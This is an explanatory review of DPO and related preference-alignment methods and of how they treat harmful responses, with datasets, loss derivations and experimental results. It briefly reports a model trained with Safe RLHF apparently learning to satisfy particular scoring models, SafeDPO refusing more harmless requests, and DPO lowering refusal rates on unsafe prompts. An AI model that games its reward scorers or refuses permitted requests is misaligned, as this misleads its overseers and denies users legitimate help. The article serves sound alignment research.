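# Direct preference alignment: how it handles harmful content and what it learns from dispreferred responses

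## How preference comparisons train a model

Direct preference alignment is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison contains a request, two answers, and a label showing which one a rater preferred. Training uses these comparisons to adjust the model directly, by lowering the value of a single loss function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, usually called DPO. Before that, developers mostly trained a second model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that scored highly.

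Developers train models on preferences both to make them helpful and to make them decline dangerous requests. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, argued that direct methods handle harmful content poorly and use the worse answers inefficiently. How far these criticisms hold depends on exactly what the loss measures, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so researchers work with the natural logarithm of this probability. A rise of 1 in the logarithm means the response is about 2.7 times as likely as before, and a rise of 5 means about 148 times.

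### Preference data

Each record of preference data is a triplet $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. Many papers call the two responses "chosen" and "rejected", or "winning" and "losing" (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The subscripts $w$ and $l$ stand for "winning" and "losing". Both responses usually come from a language model. The rater who compares them is often a crowdworker, as in the data that *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes.

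HH-RLHF (the first two letters stand for "helpful" and "harmless") is one of two datasets that recur in research on harmful content. It comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which crowdworkers talked with models from the AI company Anthropic and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness half, the workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the reply they picked is the dispreferred response. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest degree of preference and weighted the rest equally, so the labels don't record how large the difference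 between the replies was. The labels are also noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 166,800 preference records built on 44,600 prompts, with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It differs from HH-RLHF mainly in that annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately for the same pair, so the more helpful response can also be the less harmless one.

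### The route through a reward model

Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good answers. The loss is the negative log-probability of the given answer, so it doesn't compare answers or use any that the model should avoid.

The comparisons come in at the next stage, where developers train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. To get from scores to choices they need a formula for the probability that one response beats another, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

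$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. Training the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

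The formula is an assumption about how people choose, but it can be tested. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' score differences with how accurately the models predicted people's choices. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

For more than two responses there is an extension, the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking of $K$ responses as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of all $K$, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on:

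$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first ranks highest with probability 0.67, the second ranks above the third with probability 0.73, and the whole ranking has a probability of about 0.49. With $K=2$, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

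$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before preference training, which is normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text for which the reward model's scores mean little, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

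This process is laborious because the language model has to generate new text throughout training, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most developers used, needs another network to estimate how much reward to expect, as Liu and colleagues note.

### Deriving the direct loss

DPO starts from the same objective. For any reward function, the best possible model has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

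Rearranging the objective shows that maximising it is equivalent to minimising the divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and this $\pi^*$, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model therefore shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward responses, and shifts them more when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against another response by 2.7. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every response the model could write, so in practice nobody can compute it, which had made the formula hard to use directly.

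Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone and is therefore the same for both responses in a pair. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference of two rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a probability of the recorded choice that contains nothing but the language model and its frozen copy. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair, which training averages over the dataset:

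$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The implicit reward of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive if the response has become more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if less likely. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. Some papers, including the one by Zou and colleagues, report the margin without the factor $\beta$, which makes their figures ten times larger for the same model at the common setting of $\beta=0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version for full rankings in the same way, using the Plackett-Luce formula instead of Bradley-Terry.

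DPO worked well in its first tests. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, its output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Rafailov and colleagues also tested it on film reviews with a positive tone, scored by sentiment, and on single replies to prompts from HH-RLHF, scored by GPT-4's preferences. They did not measure how often a model refused unsafe requests.

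### What one update does

Training lowers the loss by small steps against its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. For DPO the gradient on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The square bracket combines a term that would raise the probability of the preferred response with one that would lower the probability of the dispreferred response. The bracket is multiplied by a weight that sets how much the pair counts, $\sigma$ of the dispreferred response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's. At the start of training the model equals its reference copy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the model ranks a pair wrongly, with the dispreferred response's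 reward 2 higher, the weight rises to 0.88. If the preferred response's reward is 2 higher, the weight falls to 0.12, and with a lead of 5 it is below 0.01. Training therefore focuses mostly on pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues consider the weight essential because a version without it could make the model degenerate.

"Wrongly" here refers to implicit reward, which measures how much a response's likelihood has changed from the reference model. A response can have the higher implicit reward and still be the less likely of the two.

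### Two ways to the same loss

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so very different changes can produce the same loss. For example, the preferred response's log-probability might rise by 5 while the dispreferred response's falls by 15, or both might fall, by 5 and 25 respectively. The difference is 20 in both cases, which $\beta=0.1$ scales to 2, so the loss is the same.

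| | At the start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability, preferred response | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Change in log-probability, dispreferred response | 0 | −15 | −25 |
| Gap between the two changes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Reward margin (gap times 0.1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Weight in the gradient | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Probability of the preferred response | unchanged | about 148 times higher | about 148 times lower |

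The loss is the same in both cases, yet in case B the model has become far less likely to give the answer that the rater preferred. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability that both responses lost went to responses outside the pair, which this pair's loss leaves out. A third case is more worrying when the dispreferred response is dangerous. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses rise by 25 and 5, the loss is again 0.127, but the dangerous response is now 148 times as likely as before.

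A margin-based loss specifies how far apart the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses should be, but not what each should be. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this under-specification in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. In real training, they observed cases where both log-probabilities rose and cases where both fell.

This is consistent with the derivation of DPO. If the data compared every possible response with every other, the differences in log-probability would determine each response's probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. A dataset with a single pair per prompt determines only one difference. Some other direct losses partly make up for this with an extra term. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC-HF), one of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey, penalises a pair only while the difference between its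 log-probabilities is below a set size, and adds a separate term that directly raises the probability of a good answer.

Even if training always made the dispreferred response less likely, that would not show that the model had become safe. The response is one particular text, and a model may become millions of times less likely to write it and still give the same dangerous instructions in other words. To find out how often a model produces harmful output, researchers have to send it unsafe requests and judge its responses. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, with 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics and 20 rewordings of each instruction, from slang to other languages. A response counts as fulfilling a request if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning.

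### The two charges

Zou and colleagues review methods that align a model through a single loss, and list "poor handling of harmful content" and "inefficient utilization of dispreferred responses" among the methods' limitations. They argue both points from the form of the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry losses before presenting any experiments.

Their objection to the Plackett-Luce loss concerns how it treats harmful answers in the lower places of a ranking. Suppose a harmless answer ranks first, one with some malicious content second, and one with illegal instructions third. The formula includes a factor for the second answer beating the third, so the loss ends up, in their words, "inadvertently treating harmful outputs as 'preferred' alternatives". Arithmetic supports this, at least at the start of training. While all three implicit rewards are zero, the factor for first place pushes the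 second answer's reward down with a strength of 1/3, and the factor for second place pushes it up with a strength of 1/2, so the net push on the partly malicious answer is upwards. This doesn't establish what a trained model will write, since the pushes on different responses interact through shared parameters.

That factor disappears when there are only two responses, so ordinary DPO on pairs has this problem only if the preferred response is itself harmful. Zou and colleagues criticize the Bradley-Terry loss for a different reason. They argue that it pushes the model away from one dispreferred response per prompt, "leaving other problematic responses unaddressed".

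Zou and colleagues also argue that the two losses are inefficient in different ways. The Plackett-Luce loss, in their view, treats all dispreferred responses alike when it compares them with the best response, although some could teach the model more than others. The Bradley-Terry loss reduces a ranking to one pair and discards the other responses. This second criticism applies only when a prompt has more than two responses. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain two per prompt, and Zou and colleagues had a model generate 100 more for each prompt before they tested their own remedy, Hard Preference Sampling.

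## When the preferred answer is itself harmful

Zou and colleagues object to the Plackett-Luce loss because they want a model to give only the harmless, most preferred response and never the harmful ones ranked below it. At the start of training, the term that ranks a harmful second response above a worse third one outweighs the term that pushes the second response down. That balance changes as the rewards move apart, so the first training step alone doesn't show whether their objection is correct.

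### A ranking with two harmful answers

Suppose a ranking contains a safe response, a harmful one and a worse one, with implicit rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The Plackett-Luce loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{PL}}=-\log\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}-\log\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

Its derivative with respect to the harmful response's reward is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{PL}}}{\partial r_2}=\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}-\frac{e^{r_3}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

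With all three rewards at zero this is −1/6, and since training moves against the derivative, the harmful response's reward rises at first.

Zou and colleagues propose keeping only the first term of the loss, so that the safe response must rank above the others, whose order doesn't matter. The derivative for the harmful response is then +1/3, so the first step lowers its reward. According to Zou and colleagues, when several responses are available, pairwise Bradley-Terry methods compare only the best and the worst, so the loss has no direct effect on the middle one.

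The table gives the derivatives of the three losses, then the implicit rewards after five steps of size 1, assuming that training can change each of the three rewards independently.

| | Safe | Harmful | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at the start, full ranking | −2/3 | −1/6 | +5/6 |
| Derivative at the start, safe against the rest | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| Derivative at the start, safe against worst | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
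| Reward after five steps, full ranking | 1.86 | 0.03 | −1.89 |
| Reward after five steps, safe against the rest | 1.73 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Reward after five steps, safe against worst | 1.18 | 0 | −1.18 |

The first step on the full ranking raises the harmful response's reward to 1/6, which, with $\beta=0.1$, makes the response about five times as likely as under the reference model. Once the harmful response is clearly ahead of the worse one, the term for second place weakens, and the term for first place starts to lower the reward. After five steps, the reward is 0.03, close to where it began, whereas under the loss that compares the safe response with the rest, it is −0.87, which makes the harmful response thousands of times less likely than before.

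In this example, the ranking loss mostly fails to push the harmful response down, which is a milder fault than pushing it up. It also pushes the worst response down about twice as far as the alternative does. A developer who considers all harmful output equally unacceptable would choose the alternative, but one who cares a lot about severity might not.

These figures measure changes from the reference model, so they don't predict what a trained model will write. A very rare response can become five times as likely and still never appear, and a common one can lose reward and stay common. The calculation also leaves out shared parameters and all responses outside the ranking.

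Zou and colleagues object to the zero that the table shows for pairwise losses. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, starts from the loss that compares the safe response with all the others. But pairs can also teach a model to favour harmful answers more directly, when the labels mark those answers as preferred.

### Pairs without a safe answer

A harmful response can be preferred when both responses are unsafe and the rater picks the less harmful one, in which case the pair gives the model no safe response to learn from. A harmful response can also be preferred when the rater judges helpfulness and the unsafe response does more of what the user asked. In both cases, the derivative for the preferred response is −1/2 at the start of training, so the upward push on it is three times as strong as that on the harmful response in the ranking above.

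Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF appear to contain two unsafe responses. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the responses in 43,452 of the dataset's pairs under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The model rated the preferred response unsafe in 82.2% of them. Since "preferred" here means the safer of the two, the other response in those pairs must nearly always have been unsafe too. A pair that ranks the milder of two harmful answers first lacks a safe answer, but its order is correct, so Kumar and colleagues go too far when they call the labels "effectively inverted".

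An earlier paper, *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), sorted a version of the dataset with over 300,000 pairs and found that only 51,166 of them, at most 17%, had one safe and one unsafe response. It also reports that a safety reward model did worse on its developers' test set when they added the pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe. The developers found that the two responses in such pairs were hard to tell apart in safety. This test was of a reward model, so it doesn't show that the same pairs damage a model trained with DPO.

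How Ji and colleagues built the dataset helps explain the high share. Language models wrote most of the prompts, with instructions to cover each category of harm at each level of severity. The responses came from Llama base models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, rather than from chat models with safety training. Such models often give two harmful responses to the same dangerous request.

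The 82.2% is one judge's estimate under one policy, and the exact share depends on both. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a system for applying safety policies, describes PKU-SafeRLHF's labels as judgements of the response alone, so a harmless reply to a harmful prompt counts as safe. Some of these labels flipped under the paper's stricter rubric, mostly for responses that presented harm-related facts neutrally.

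*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the helpfulness labels prefer an unsafe response because it is more helpful, but does not report what share do. In its experiments, a model fine-tuned on the dataset gave safe responses to 45.5% of test prompts, and DPO on the helpfulness labels reduced this to 37.6%.

HH-RLHF has a different problem. Kumar and colleagues checked 49,388 of its single-turn pairs and found that 87.2% of the dispreferred responses were safe. They attribute this to labels that mark the less helpful response rather than the less safe one. Training on such a pair with DPO pushes the model away from a safe answer.

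### Safe RLHF and the cost model

A comparison can't record that both responses are unacceptable, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. Safety labels on the individual responses can supply this information. Safe RLHF, a reinforcement learning method that Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2023, uses these labels to train a second scoring model. Papers on later direct methods use Safe RLHF as their main baseline.

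The reward model $r(x,y)$ in Safe RLHF learns from helpfulness comparisons alone. The second model, called the cost model and written $c(x,y)$, scores harm. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, set out its loss. If $y_+$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_+)-c(x,y_-)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_+\,c(x,y_+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_-\,c(x,y_-)\big)$$

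where each $s$ is 1 if the response is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two fix the zero point by pushing the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. A pair of two unsafe responses is therefore useful here. Both costs go up, and the worse response's cost goes up further, so the model learns about severity without learning that the milder response is good.

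Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, subject to a limit on the average cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le C_{\mathrm{limit}}$$

Ji and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF with three Alpaca models. The trained models beat their originals on harmlessness in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons, versus 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning from a single overall preference. Safe RLHF also did better on helpfulness for all three models. Since the training method and the labels both changed, the results don't show how much of Safe RLHF's advantage came from separating helpfulness from harm.

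### Constrained DPO

Liu, Zheng and Sun wanted to meet the same limit without reinforcement learning. Their method, Constrained DPO, uses a non-negative weight $\lambda$ to combine the two scores into one:

$$r_\lambda(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the best model has the same form as in DPO, with $r_\lambda$ in place of $r$. But the labels in the dataset don't follow $r_\lambda$, so Constrained DPO scores both responses in every pair with pretrained reward and cost models, draws a new label from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to $r_\lambda$, and runs ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs.

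Suppose an unsafe response has reward 3 and cost 2, and a safe response has reward 1 and cost −1. With $\lambda=0$, the unsafe response gets the "preferred" label with probability 0.88. This probability falls to 0.69 with $\lambda=0.4$ and to 0.27 with $\lambda=1$.

The method finds a suitable weight by dual gradient descent. After each round of DPO, it estimates the average cost of the new model's responses and updates the weight:

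$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-C_{\mathrm{limit}}\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. $\lambda$ falls if the average cost is below the limit and rises if it is above, which makes the next set of labels favour safe responses more strongly. After a set number of rounds, the method returns the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun prove that DPO on the relabelled data gives the best model for a given $\lambda$, provided the dataset is large enough and fits the combined preferences perfectly.

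They trained on 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset related to PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from the pretrained Llama-2-7B model. For the test, they sampled five responses to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them with reward and cost models. The limit on average cost was 0. Beaver-v1 in the table is a model Dai and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost |
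|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

The DPO model was both the most helpful and the most harmful, as one would expect from training aimed at helpfulness. Constrained DPO stayed within the harm limit with either weight. It earned more reward than Beaver-v1 but also scored higher on harm. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Beaver-v1 started from a different model, a reproduction of Alpaca-7B.

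Liu, Zheng and Sun regard $\lambda=0.4$ as the best setting because it gives the higher reward within the limit. But the limit applies to the average cost, in which very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If the spread in the table is a standard deviation and the costs roughly follow a bell curve, about 49% of the responses with $\lambda=0.4$ have a cost above zero and are therefore unsafe. The figure would be about 22% with $\lambda=1$ and about 13% for Beaver-v1. Liu, Zheng and Sun claim a "safety guarantee", but it covers only the mean, and they acknowledge that their objective focuses less on the variance.

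Constrained DPO also keeps pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and one of them gets the "preferred" label whatever the value of $\lambda$. The method needs a reward model and a cost model throughout, so it gives up part of what made DPO attractive, as Liu, Zheng and Sun concede. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a less demanding method that first runs standard DPO on helpfulness preferences, then uses the resulting model as the source of reward information while training on harm preferences.

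### SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues replace the limit on average cost with a stricter condition that every response have a cost of zero or less. In their derivation, an unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity. The formula for the best model multiplies the reference model's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an unsafe response has a probability of zero.

Kim and colleagues therefore edit the data so that a safe response always beats an unsafe one, regardless of which the rater found more helpful. They leave out comparisons between two unsafe responses, because both have zero probability in the ideal model.

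| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | What SafeDPO does with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps it |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps it and adds an offset |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reverses it and adds an offset |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops it |

The loss for an edited pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-(h_l-h_w)\Delta\big)$$

where $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The offset $\Delta$ therefore applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Kim and colleagues set it to 10 in their main experiments. With an offset of 10, a pair's weight in the gradient starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5, and doesn't fall to 0.5 until the reward margin reaches 10. At $\beta=0.1$, this is a gap of 100 between the changes in the two log-probabilities.

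If the offset is too large, the weight stays near 1 and the loss keeps pushing down the unsafe response long after the model has learned to distinguish it from the safe one. Rafailov and colleagues had warned that a loss without the shrinking weight could make a model degenerate. Kim and colleagues saw helpfulness decline at an offset of 50.

The SafeDPO paper proves that its method has the same ideal solution as the strict constraint, and that the offset doesn't change that solution. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt, which the paper considers mild because a refusal is always possible. However, the proof applies only to a perfect optimum. Training on a finite set of pairs never brings an implicit reward to minus infinity, and it doesn't directly constrain unsafe responses outside the dataset, so experiments are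 needed to determine how safe the model becomes.

Kim and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model that they first fine-tuned on the same data. They compared SafeDPO with three versions of DPO, which used the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and the helpfulness labels without any pair whose preferred response was unsafe. They also compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey as DPO under an explicit safety constraint. For SACPO, they used a published model instead of training their own.

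The next table gives the share of safe responses according to a cost model and according to GPT-4. A reward model scored helpfulness on a scale where the fine-tuned starting model gets 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels gets 10.

| Method | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0.0 |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10.0 |
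| DPO, unsafe preferred responses removed | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.1 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.2 |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.8 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.6 |

Removing all the harmful preferred answers (third row) raised the share of safe responses by only 12 points, to about half, which is little better than the starting model. The bad labels were making the model worse, but removing them did not make it safe. SafeDPO goes further by reversing the pairs in which an unsafe response beat a safe one, so that the model learns to prefer the safe response. These pairs are probably the most instructive in the dataset because they show the model when to give up some apparent helpfulness. Even without the offset, SafeDPO performed about as well as Safe RLHF.

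The experiments are less clear about pairs in which both responses are unsafe. DPO on harmlessness labels keeps these pairs and still raised the share of safe responses by 30 points over the starting model, so favoring the milder of two harmful answers evidently didn't outweigh the rest of the training. When Kim and colleagues added the offset of 10 to this version of DPO, the share reached 93.9%, against 97.2% for SafeDPO in the same comparison. They describe the gains from adding the offset to the DPO variants as modest and insufficient. That description fits the two versions with helpfulness labels, which reached 51.6% and 62.1%, but it understates the result for the harmlessness version, which was safer than Safe RLHF was in the main experiment. Dropping the pairs of unsafe responses can explain at most part of the remaining 3-point gap, because the two methods also rank pairs of safe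 responses differently.

### How SafeDPO compares with Safe RLHF

SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF depends on who scores the responses. Kim and colleagues asked five people to label responses to 100 test questions, with two responses per question from each method. The annotators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 93.2% of Safe RLHF's and 43% of the starting model's. The difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is too small to show which is safer on a sample of this size.

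The same annotators rated the starting model far more helpful, at 86.8% compared with about 50% for both safety methods, although the reward model had given it the lowest score. The two measures are based on different definitions of helpfulness. The annotators were told to count a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if that meant explaining how to abuse a pet unnoticed. In the dataset, such responses are often labeled unhelpful. Reward models trained on those labels therefore give some credit for safety when they score helpfulness, and GPT-4 does too.

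To reduce this effect, Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare the helpfulness of SafeDPO and Safe RLHF only where both gave a safe response. SafeDPO won 59.7% of these comparisons.

Safe RLHF scores 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scores 1.3 under an older pair of scoring models that closely resemble the ones Safe RLHF trains against. This advantage disappeared under other judges, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that Safe RLHF had learned to satisfy particular scoring models. SafeDPO still had the larger share of safe responses, 96% to 91%.

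The difference in computation is much clearer. SafeDPO took 1,388 seconds to train, while Safe RLHF took about 35,200 seconds including its reward and cost models, roughly 25 times as long. Safe RLHF also uses six networks in its reinforcement learning stage, while SafeDPO needs only the model in training and its reference copy. Between 95.5% and 97.9% of SafeDPO's responses were safe across models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

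### The price of safety labels

Beyond what ordinary DPO uses, SafeDPO needs only a label saying whether each response is safe. It doesn't need the separate harmlessness comparisons that Safe RLHF uses. For existing datasets, a classifier could supply the labels fairly cheaply. Ji and colleagues trained one on PKU-SafeRLHF that judged safety correctly 93% of the time. *Suan* (2026), a later attempt to correct DPO's safety training, adopted SafeDPO's data format and rebuilt PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with the two extra safety labels for each pair. It also used those labels to construct the pairs for its ordinary DPO baseline, so "DPO" in that work means something quite different from DPO on helpfulness labels.

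The loss of data may be a bigger problem. If Kumar and colleagues' estimate is right, dropping pairs of two unsafe responses would leave fewer than 8,000 of the 43,452 pairs they checked. Most of the lost information is about severity. Two unsafe responses can differ greatly in how much damage they would do, but SafeDPO treats both as infinitely bad. If the trained model does produce something harmful, its preference training will not have taught it to favour the lesser harm. Safe RLHF keeps this information in its cost model, and the Plackett-Luce loss that Zou and colleagues criticise also keeps it.

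SafeDPO also depends heavily on accurate labels. If a labeller wrongly marks a safe response as unsafe, the method may drop a useful pair or reverse a correct one, and SafeDPO applies the full offset to reversed pairs. This is most likely to happen with borderline responses, like those whose labels changed in *CourtGuard*. Strictness has a drawback even when the labels are correct, since SafeDPO refused more harmless requests than the other methods in a separate test.

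## When training to refuse makes a model comply

Even with correct labels, DPO can make a model less safe. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant only to make it refuse unsafe prompts. The loss went down as it should, but the refusal rate on those same prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the preferred responses falls while the preference loss improves. For a dataset $D$, displacement has occurred if the average log-probability of the preferred responses is lower after training than before:

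$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

When preferred responses lose probability, other responses gain it. This displacement is benign if the responses that gain are about as good, such as a reworded refusal, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier papers had noticed that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. Razin and colleagues count this as catastrophic displacement too, because such questions have few correct answers, so almost any probability those answers lose goes to wrong ones.

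### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues worked out when a training step lowers the probability of the preferred response. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $g_l$ that of the dispreferred response's. Each is a long vector showing how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would raise that log-probability. One step against the DPO gradient changes the parameters by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where the positive number $C$ combines the step size, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. For a small step, a log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters, so

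$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. The preferred response becomes more likely only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the dispreferred response becomes less likely only if it is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. The gap between the two responses grows by $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss improves whether or not these conditions hold.

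| Squared norm, preferred | Squared norm, dispreferred | Inner product | Change, preferred | Change, dispreferred | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5C | −3.5C | +4C |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5C | −2.5C | +2C |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5C | +0.5C | +2C |

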